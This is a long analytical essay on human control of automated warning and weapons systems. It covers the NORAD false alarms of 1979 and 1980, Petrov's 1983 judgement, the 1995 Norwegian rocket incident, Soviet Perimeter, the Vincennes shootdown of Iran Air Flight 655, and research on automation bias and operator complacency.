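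On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. NORAD was testing software on the computers that also processed its live warnings, and a simulated attack from the test had reached the regular displays. After Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account the National Security Archive considers a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated", and a letter to the Air Force chief of staff in March 1980 left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

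The three screens agreed because they had the same source, so comparing them could not confirm an attack. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers reviewed the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations within minutes, and neither showed an attack. Gulf News reports that the alarm was resolved in six minutes. By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war had taken off without him.

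Senator Gary Hart later visited NORAD and asked why anyone had allowed testing on that computer. The briefers replied that NORAD had seen the danger and requested a separate machine, but had not received it for "lack of funds". After the alarm, NORAD got the funding and set up a separate test centre at a cost of $16 million.

The best-known story about the alarm comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later headed the CIA. In Gates's telling, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he waited for confirmation. Odom called again to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say it was a false alarm.

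Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the date is uncertain. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes supports that. The hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and filled the screens with twos. Someone may have merged the two alarms in memory. If the story is broadly right, the warning came much closer to the president than the public heard at the time. *The New York Times* had reported, citing its sources, that the alarm was not urgent enough to justify notifying top officials.

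That report also disturbed Moscow. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter on 14 November that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and objected especially that American leaders had apparently known nothing about it. The Carter administration called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought a draft of this reply was "kindergarten stuff". In a memo that may never have reached the secretary of state, he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he worried about complacency.

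### Twos in place of zeros, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts so that they would notice if a line failed. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the missile counts. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in the device that assembled the messages and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The error occurred after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis, so NORAD's own screens were correct, but its staff had no display of what NORAD was sending to everyone else. GAO found that the software made too few checks on outgoing messages. A feature intended to make the system more reliable had allowed it to report an attack that no sensor had detected.

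The first sign came on 28 May and lasted six seconds. Officers recognised it as an anomaly and did nothing, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The alarm of 3 June lasted about half an hour. Official accounts differ by a minute or so, but the sequence in Washington time was roughly this:

| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
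| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | The duty controller ordered crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 to 2:29 | The screen cleared | NORAD reported all clear; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
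| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | | The Pentagon's duty officer convened a display conference; NORAD judged the data false a minute later |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer convened a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally confirmed that there was no threat |
| 2:57 | | The conference ended; Strategic Air Command stood down a minute later |

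Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. The direct feed from the sensors had worked as the independent check.

Ten minutes after the first conference began, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alarm to a higher level, a threat assessment conference, despite knowing that NORAD had already ruled out an attack. Hart and Goldwater report that the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference also triggers other procedures, and one of them sent an aircraft into the air for several hours. The officer had correct information and enough time, but the procedures seem to have offered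 no simple way to declare the display broken.

Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack. The officer could see that the two displays disagreed, but the instructions did not require them to agree before an alert.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. It also added a software check meant to recognise the error if it returned. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the check failed to identify it immediately. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines, as it had when the same fault misled it three days earlier. The display conference ended about four minutes after the first false reading, but Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 17 minutes after that reading.

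Investigators were almost certain that the chip was the cause. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the failure in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Stray twos also do not explain every false reading, since the Pentagon's screens showed six missiles on 6 June.

The repairs would help even if the chip was not the only cause. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added checks that compared each outgoing message with the original data, and installed a screen that showed its staff what they were sending. NORAD's commander now had to release any real warning. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed before alerting the crews. In August, Brown reported in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) that the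 main warning computer had not been used as the primary source since 6 June.

These changes increased people's effective authority. NORAD's staff could now see their own messages, and the officer in Nebraska had instructions to doubt the screen.

### Five launches from Montana, September 1983

Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes of warning. The Oko satellites, which the Soviet Union brought into service in the early 1980s, were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that checked their warnings. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then another, and eventually five in all.

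*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the alarm to sunlight. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the missile fields in Montana at a very shallow angle. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight before it reached the sensor. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. Any high clouds over Montana that day would have been above most of the absorbing air and could have reflected sunlight into the sensor. The paper calls this reconstruction a guess, but it fits the geometry. It also fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision the following year to start watching the same fields from a different angle, using another satellite over the Atlantic.

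Petrov had no such second view. Radar could not have confirmed or ruled out the launches until about half of the missiles' flight time had passed. He reasoned that the United States would begin a war with a massive strike, not five missiles, and judged the alarm false. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but in other accounts he telephoned his superiors and told them the system was wrong. Officers from the General Staff were apparently already calling him for information, so the computer may have passed the warning on without him.

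The account of what Petrov thought and did that night comes largely from his own later testimony, which nobody has given a good reason to doubt. Investigators questioned his conduct afterwards, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment that the authorities had rushed into service.

Petrov's testimony is not enough to support the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war, because that claim assumes Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone. Several levels of command stood above his bunker, and each could have recognised the error. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and one of the three authors, told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. If that held in 1983, a confirmed alarm would probably have made Soviet forces prepare for retaliation, which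 would have been dangerous in a tense year but well short of a launch. The earlier article is more cautious and calls the launch arrangements of the time unclear.

None of this makes Petrov's judgement less impressive, since he did not know what his superiors would do either. Formally, he had authority only to assess the warning. His effective authority came from knowing what an American attack would probably look like, which the computer did not take into account.

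### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Seeing only one missile would not have ruled out an attack, because Russian planners had considered the possibility that the first missile would arrive alone and explode at high altitude to blind their radars before the rest arrived.

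Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The crews seem to have assessed the rocket quickly. Most accounts say it took them a few minutes, although one Russian newspaper said half an hour. One officer told *Izvestia* in 1997 that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and so required no extraordinary action.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Within two days, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "black" suitcase, the briefcase that linked him to his nuclear commanders, for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with them. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agrees that the system automatically activated the briefcase, but says the alert reportedly never reached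 the crews at the missile bases.

Podvig thinks the alarm probably got no higher than the command centre of the early warning forces, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Officials had motives for staging it. Russia's war in Chechnya was going badly, and *Kommersant* observed at the time that the rocket gave Yeltsin a chance to remind the world of his arsenal. The warning forces were also trying to fend off a takeover by the missile forces.

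Yeltsin's own statement is the main direct evidence for the dramatic version. He had an interest in making it, though Sokov's account supports part of it. Neither Sokov nor Podvig, however, describes a system about to launch. Podvig, who rated the incident three out of ten for danger, says that Russia's system would not launch anything in response to a single missile. His 2002 study, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, similarly concluded that the system seemed able to detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches.

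### Did the human checks work?

Hart and Goldwater thought that in June 1980 the electronics had produced wrong information, people had evaluated it correctly, and "the total system worked properly". They denied that the United States had come anywhere near starting a nuclear war. Brown told Carter that further false alerts were likely, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. These views are close to what organisation theorists call high reliability theory, which holds that an institution can run a dangerous technology almost without accidents if it puts safety first, duplicates its important parts and learns from errors.

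The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a normal accident. Perrow argued that in a system with many interacting parts and little slack, small faults will sometimes combine in unforeseen ways, and that added safety devices can create new combinations. The test messages of June 1980 are a good example. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the alarms pointed to problems in the design of the command system. He also argued that the same alarms might have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers would have been quicker to launch bombers.

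The evidence about learning supports both sides of this dispute. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and it stopped testing software on the live system. But the lesson it drew from the November alarm was about test data, and seven months later false numbers entered the system by another route. Strategic Air Command reacted to the faulty chip the same way twice within three days. GAO (1985), in testimony to Congress, judged that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

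Hart and Goldwater are right that the false alarms did not bring the United States close to war. Starting a bomber's engines is a reversible precaution, and senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before an attack. Their stronger conclusion, that people can be relied on to catch such errors, goes beyond the evidence. People correctly ended all four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, but people who misjudged one in four on average would still get four in a row right about a third of the time.

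They also had easy cases. The sensors detected no missiles in November 1979 or June 1980, relations with Moscow were poor but no war seemed imminent, and the faulty chip produced numbers that made no sense. If it had sent the same believable number to every post, the officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt, leaving only the comparison with the sensors, which Petrov could not make.

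Hart and Goldwater worried instead that the officers might become too ready to disbelieve warnings. They asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system. A crew that dismisses every strange display will never start a war by mistake, but it also cannot warn of a real attack. For related reasons, Hart and Goldwater wanted one command to judge whether an attack was under way and another to manage the response.

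### Perimeter and the promises of human control

Soviet leaders worried that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. During the 1980s their engineers developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could launch a nuclear strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch special rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Blair was uneasy that this "put launch orders in the hands of a few, with so much automation".

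One argument for Perimeter is that a leader who trusts it has less reason to launch on warning, since retaliation will follow even if the alarm is real and the leader dies. The system moved the last decision from the leadership to junior officers in a bunker, but it could give the leadership time to wait. Because Russia keeps the records secret, it remains uncertain how well Perimeter would have worked and how free those officers would have been to refuse.

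In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month the United States enacted the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which declares it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

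Congress set no end date for that declaration, so it still applies in 2026, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty. The statement by Biden and Xi is weaker because it is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. Since Biden left office in January 2025, it has bound his successor only politically.

Both texts protect human control over the decision to launch. People kept that control throughout the American false alarms, but the errors arose earlier, in a radar that had never detected the moon before or a message that nobody at NORAD could see. A president who ordered a launch because of a false display would still have taken a positive human action.

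## Aegis and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew came to believe it was a fighter diving at them. In the American missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the screens were wrong and officers recognised the error.

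Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony, minute by minute. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements that disagree on an important point.

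### What Aegis did and what it left to the crew

Aegis is a combat system for warships, made up of a powerful radar, missiles and the computers that connect them. It can follow several hundred objects almost simultaneously. The computers open a track for each one, compare it with tracks that other ships send over a data link, and recommend weapons.

How much more the computers do depends on "doctrine", the instructions that the crew enters beforehand. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a general Navy specification, describes them as a way to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, quotes a document saying that the computers on later Aegis cruisers issue engagement orders automatically "when authorized by doctrine". So a captain, like a Patriot commander choosing a mode, decides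 before any target appears whether the computer may order a shot or only propose one. That morning, one of the Vincennes's close-in guns was in automatic mode, ready to fire by itself, but "hold fire" was switched on, which prevented it from firing.

In the public version of Fogarty's report, the section on the doctrine settings in force that day is blank. But people clearly fired the missiles. An operator asked for spoken confirmation of the order and pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and Captain Will Rogers turned a key.

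Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised that it could, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew had to infer the type from transponder replies, radar emissions, airline schedules, the aircraft's route and behaviour, and whether its pilot answered the radio.

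### The seven minutes

The United States had been escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark that May, new rules of engagement made clear that American captains did not have to be shot at before responding. In April 1988 American and Iranian forces fought in the waters where the Vincennes would later fire on Flight 655, and Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also handled airliners. Iran had since moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

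At about 9:45 Iranian time on 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. (Some American accounts give times half an hour earlier.) The cruiser headed for the boats at high speed with a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, and opened fire at 10:13. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late.

In the table, the ranges and altitudes come from the ship's computers. Ranges are in nautical miles, each 1.85 kilometres.

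| Iranian time | Range | Altitude in feet | On the Vincennes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports an F-14; a gun jams |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | Reports of falling altitude reach Rogers at about this range |
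| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers orders the launch |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing instruction that the Navy has kept secret. From then on, the crew were looking for evidence that it was harmless. The flight schedule did not help them identify it, because Flight 655 had not left at its scheduled time of 9:50. In *The Fog of War*, a short history by the Navy's chief historian, Cox (2018) also blames a difference in time zones and poor light in the combat information centre, where the officers were directing the fight.

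The airliner was inside its 20-mile-wide corridor, but a little over three miles from the centre. The large display in front of the ship's air warfare officer showed the corridor as a single line. Rogers had noticed that airliners usually kept to the middle, so he counted this one's distance from the centre as a sign of hostility.

American ships sent nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the civil one. The warnings identified the aircraft by its course, speed and position, and some of those on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". Fogarty found the Navy's standard wording ambiguous and thought the pilot, busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, a 1993 article sharply critical of Rogers,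 the Navy later told the international civil aviation authority that only one warning was unmistakably meant for the airliner. The frigate USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

Meanwhile, the surface fight was getting harder. When the forward gun jammed, the ship turned tightly at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

### How the airliner became an F-14

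The crew's best evidence that the aircraft was a fighter came from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Civil and military transponders both reply in Mode III, but only military ones use Mode II. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missile hit. At 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

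He had read it from a separate IFF display, which accepted replies only from a chosen band of distances, called a range gate. The gate did not follow the selected track, so an operator had to move it by hand. The supervisor had selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the gate stayed at the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. A layer of air near the sea surface was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, although nobody identified which one.

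The main computer never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track. After the supervisor's report, the petty officer who kept the track information up to date challenged the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but remained convinced it was an F-14.

Another operator then typed "F-14" as a tag beside the track on the large display, so a person's guess now appeared next to a position that the computer had calculated. Crist called the result "a positive, authoritative identification", and the crew treated it as one, although it did not merit that confidence. One officer objected when he noticed the aircraft slowly climbing. He jumped up and told Rogers it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

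### Correct altitudes and reports of a dive

The tapes recorded a continuous climb, and the altitudes reported to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The petty officer with the track information then began reporting that it was descending. He broke into the internal voice circuit whenever he could, because he feared the officers were forgetting the aircraft during the gun battle, and by the end he was shouting. The air warfare officer passed the reports to Rogers without looking at the readout on his own console, which would have shown the altitude rising. He told the inquiry that he "had no reason to doubt them".

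Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain this, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the petty officer was sure an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously altered what he saw to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had mixed up altitude and range.

That mistake is plausible because, as the range fell from 15 to 10 miles, the altitude in thousands of feet was also between 10 and 15, but rising. Anyone who mistook the range for the altitude would have seen a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist gives for the reported dive. The petty officer later remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. The two explanations are compatible, since a person who expects a dive is less likely to notice that he is reading the wrong number.

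Neither explains why several other people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. One said, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The tapes show the falling airliner near 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Fogarty traced one operator's memory to that moment, and the other memories may have the same origin. Three people supported the petty officer's account of a descent, but Crowe was not sure they had come to believe it independently.

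### The two aircraft numbered 4474

Dotterway's thesis offers a different explanation, based on interviews with Rogers. The Vincennes first assigned the airliner track number 4474, while the Sides had already assigned it 4131. When Aegis matched the two tracks, it switched to the Sides's number and released 4474 for reuse. It did not alert anyone to the change. Another American ship then gave 4474 to an A-6, a Navy attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed that track to the Vincennes at about 10:22.

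By Rogers's account, he then asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed in the old number and answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, which was true of the A-6.

The tapes support part of this. They show that the number changed and that a fire control operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22. The readout gave an altitude of 11,900 feet, a speed of 448 knots and a position 110 miles to the south-east, while Flight 655 was 20 to 25 miles away to the north. To mistake one aircraft for the other, the operator would have had to overlook the difference in position, which is possible in five seconds.

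The idea that the mix-up produced the reports of a dive has much less support. Dotterway compared the crew's memories with the tapes, removed those that came close to the recorded climb, along with some others that seemed out of place, and found that the rest suggested a descending aircraft. But removing the memories that match a climb makes it much more likely that the rest will suggest something else. Many of the remaining altitudes also fit the airliner's fall after the missile hit. The A-6's track disappeared from the ship's computers 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 10:23:45 at the latest. But several people remembered low readings at the launch, which came after 10:24.

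Fogarty's conclusion that no mix-up of track numbers occurred does not settle the matter either. He found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but Rogers's story concerns 4474. The Naval Institute article objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before 4474 reappeared. The A-6 therefore did not start the engagement, but Rogers held fire at 20 miles and made his final decision later, so he could still have heard a misleading answer in between. A later article from the same school, *The Vicennes incident*, calls the swap "one possible explanation". The evidence supports little more than that, though Cox treats the swap as established fact.

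### What the captain of the Sides thought

The Sides was about 18 miles away, with much the same data on its screens. Its captain, David Carlson, says in an account quoted in the Naval Institute article that he accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 but judged it "not a threat", because it was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Fogarty's timeline also records that he judged it no threat. Cox, however, writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be civilian.

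Some of Carlson's crew on the Sides recognised the transponder code of a flight that regularly carried pilgrims. They said they told the ship's tactical action officer, but he did not remember being told, and Carlson learned of it only after the missiles had hit. When Carlson heard that the Vincennes meant to shoot, he wondered what it was doing and checked his reasoning again. He decided that Rogers, with an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, "must know something I don't know", and did not call to ask.

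Carlson distrusted his own correct reading because the other ship was reputed to have better sensors. But the F-14 identification he deferred to had come from a supervisor's mistake with a range gate. Carlson later accepted some responsibility and said he might have called Rogers if his operators had spoken up. His position was also easier than Rogers's, since the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

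### Crowe's defence

In his endorsement, Crowe concluded that the system had performed as designed, that its data was accurate, and that the crew's mistakes were not decisive. He also wrote that the displays needed better "human engineering", so that a captain could pick out vital information without shifting his attention between screens.

The tapes support the first point, at least for the sensors and computers. That point is in tension with the third, because a system can work as designed and still be badly designed. Crowe wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Fogarty wanted the option of showing its altitude there. At the time, altitude appeared only as a number on each operator's readout, so operators had to remember the previous number to see the trend. Fogarty also recommended an IFF gate that would follow the selected track.

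Crowe's second point, the disputed one, was that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He argued that an attacker could use a civilian code or fly in a civil corridor, and that a climbing aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist disagreed about the altitude and thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on his computers, he "might not have engaged".

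Together, the readings made an attack look much less likely, although Crowe is right that no single one ruled out an F-14. The shipboard staff had correct figures for the aircraft's speed and altitude, which showed it climbing steadily at 350 to 385 knots. Fogarty gives 350 to 370 knots as the usual speed for a climbing Airbus, and American forces had seen Iranian F-14s reach 500 to 550 knots when intercepting other aircraft. Fogarty also calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

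Rogers's own conduct also counts against Crowe. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, so he was still weighing evidence, and he later included the reported dive in his reasons for firing. One fact that Crowe did not use supports him. The petty officer remembered first reporting the descent at 11 miles, and the tapes show the aircraft at 12 miles five seconds before the order to fire. If his memory was right, the report came too late to matter much. But Crowe himself placed the report 20 to 30 seconds before the order, and other witnesses heard it even earlier.

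Crist issued the air warfare officer a letter of censure for not checking the reports he passed on. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Nobody else faced discipline.

### The captain, the displays and the crew's expectations

The Naval Institute article puts most of the blame on Rogers. The crew of the Sides called his ship, the Vincennes, "Robocruiser" after an encounter a month before the shootdown, in which they thought he was provoking an Iranian frigate. On 3 July his helicopter pilot flew closer to the gunboats than the rules allowed. Rogers then took his ship towards them at high speed and into Iranian waters. He asked for permission to fire on the boats at 10:09 and received it at 10:11. Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the ship's data showed the boats turning towards the Vincennes only at 10:12.

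Rogers answered that he wanted to keep the helicopter protected and in radio contact, and he denied entering Iranian waters. The ship's tapes show that he did enter them, as Crowe acknowledged. The article therefore makes a good case that Rogers created much of the time pressure that his superiors used to excuse him. But his aggression does not explain the false IFF report or the reports of a dive. He was also more patient with the aircraft than his air warfare officer, who had urged him to fire at 20 miles.

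The poor interface explains some errors better than others. The fixed range gate probably caused the F-14 report, and the large display did not show the altitude or the width of the corridor. But the air warfare officer did not look at the console directly in front of him, which showed the correct altitude.

Fogarty's explanation, that the crew saw what they expected, accounts for that failure best. Their expectation had some basis. In the month before, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But these figures cover only the aircraft that ships chose to challenge, in a region with more than a thousand commercial flights a week. They also show that Iranian military aircraft were often nearby, but are much weaker evidence that any one of them was about to attack.

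The Naval Institute article criticizes Fogarty for not judging whether the operators were telling the truth. The tapes cannot settle that, because they contain the console readings, while the spoken reports are known mainly from testimony. A kinder explanation than lying is that expectation misled the operators, and the false memory of 7,800 feet makes this believable. It is also hard to explain otherwise why the petty officer sought more evidence by repeating the IFF challenge, got an answer that did not fit, and carried on. The Navy later funded years of research into decisions under stress.

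### Which conditions for effective authority failed

Rogers had the formal authority to fire or hold fire, and he could use it in practice. He had already held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. His superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had agreed to the engagement but told him to warn the aircraft before firing. Less's approval was a weaker safeguard than it appeared, because his headquarters had no working data link to the Vincennes and he could not check the ship's identification of the aircraft as an F-14.

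Information was the condition that failed most directly. The computers had the right altitude and transponder code, but Rogers received a spoken summary from a man he trusted. He was focused on the gunboats, and his own display was showing them.

The crew's skill also failed. Rogers seldom used the altitude readout because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. He had moved his most experienced air warfare officer to the seat beside him and also had him talk to headquarters by radio. The officer's less experienced replacement had not finished qualifying for the post and worked largely as a console operator. Crist concluded that this change removed a second check on the reports. The crew had trained well for attacks by missiles, aircraft and small boats, but Fogarty recommended adding drills with targets that flew like airliners.

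Time was short, but it mattered less than Crowe suggested. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and making his decision. That was too little time to establish beyond doubt who was flying it, but enough to read its altitude twice, which would have taken a few seconds.

People on the Vincennes still made the decision to fire. The crew followed a person's interpretation rather than the computer's data, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. That interpretation gained authority once it appeared on an Aegis display and went out under the ship's name. A rule requiring a human decision would have changed nothing, since several people had already taken part in this one. The outcome might have been different if someone had had the standing to interrupt and the crew had been in the habit of comparing the spoken report with the number on the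 screen.

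## What experiments show about people who monitor automation

Five years before the Vincennes fired on Flight 655, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators of automated systems often do badly when they are needed most. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Operators then have to handle the hardest cases without the everyday practice that would help.

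Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months only watching may perform like a novice when taking over, at a time when the plant is already behaving abnormally. Bainbridge cites studies that compare novices with experts, but does not measure the loss of skill she asserts.

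Operators also need time to understand what the process is currently doing. Some who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a Patriot operator with 25 seconds to launch doesn't have time to do that.

Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" in checking a computer's decisions. If the computer was chosen because it weighs more factors and decides faster than a person, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether a result looks acceptable.

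One remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Operators at one plant already did something similar by switching to manual at night unless managers were present. Simulators help too, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most successful systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. That advice is harder to apply to air defence, where not building the system leaves a city or an airfield exposed.

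*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Attention and competing work

Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

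Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. When people had other work as well, the reliability pattern of the automation mattered. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had a constant level of reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability.

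A person with several jobs has to look away from something, and it makes sense to look away from whatever has been behaving predictably. The experimenters called this "complacency", which makes it sound like a fault of character. The Vincennes's captain was in much the same position as their subjects when he concentrated on the gunboats and left the aircraft's altitude to others.

Bainbridge advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting test cases is a milder version of the idea, but it also raises questions.

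### Wrong prompts beside correct gauges

In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

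Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
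| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person misses something because the aid did not flag it, and an error of commission when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same results as percentages. People with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, while people without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its false prompts.

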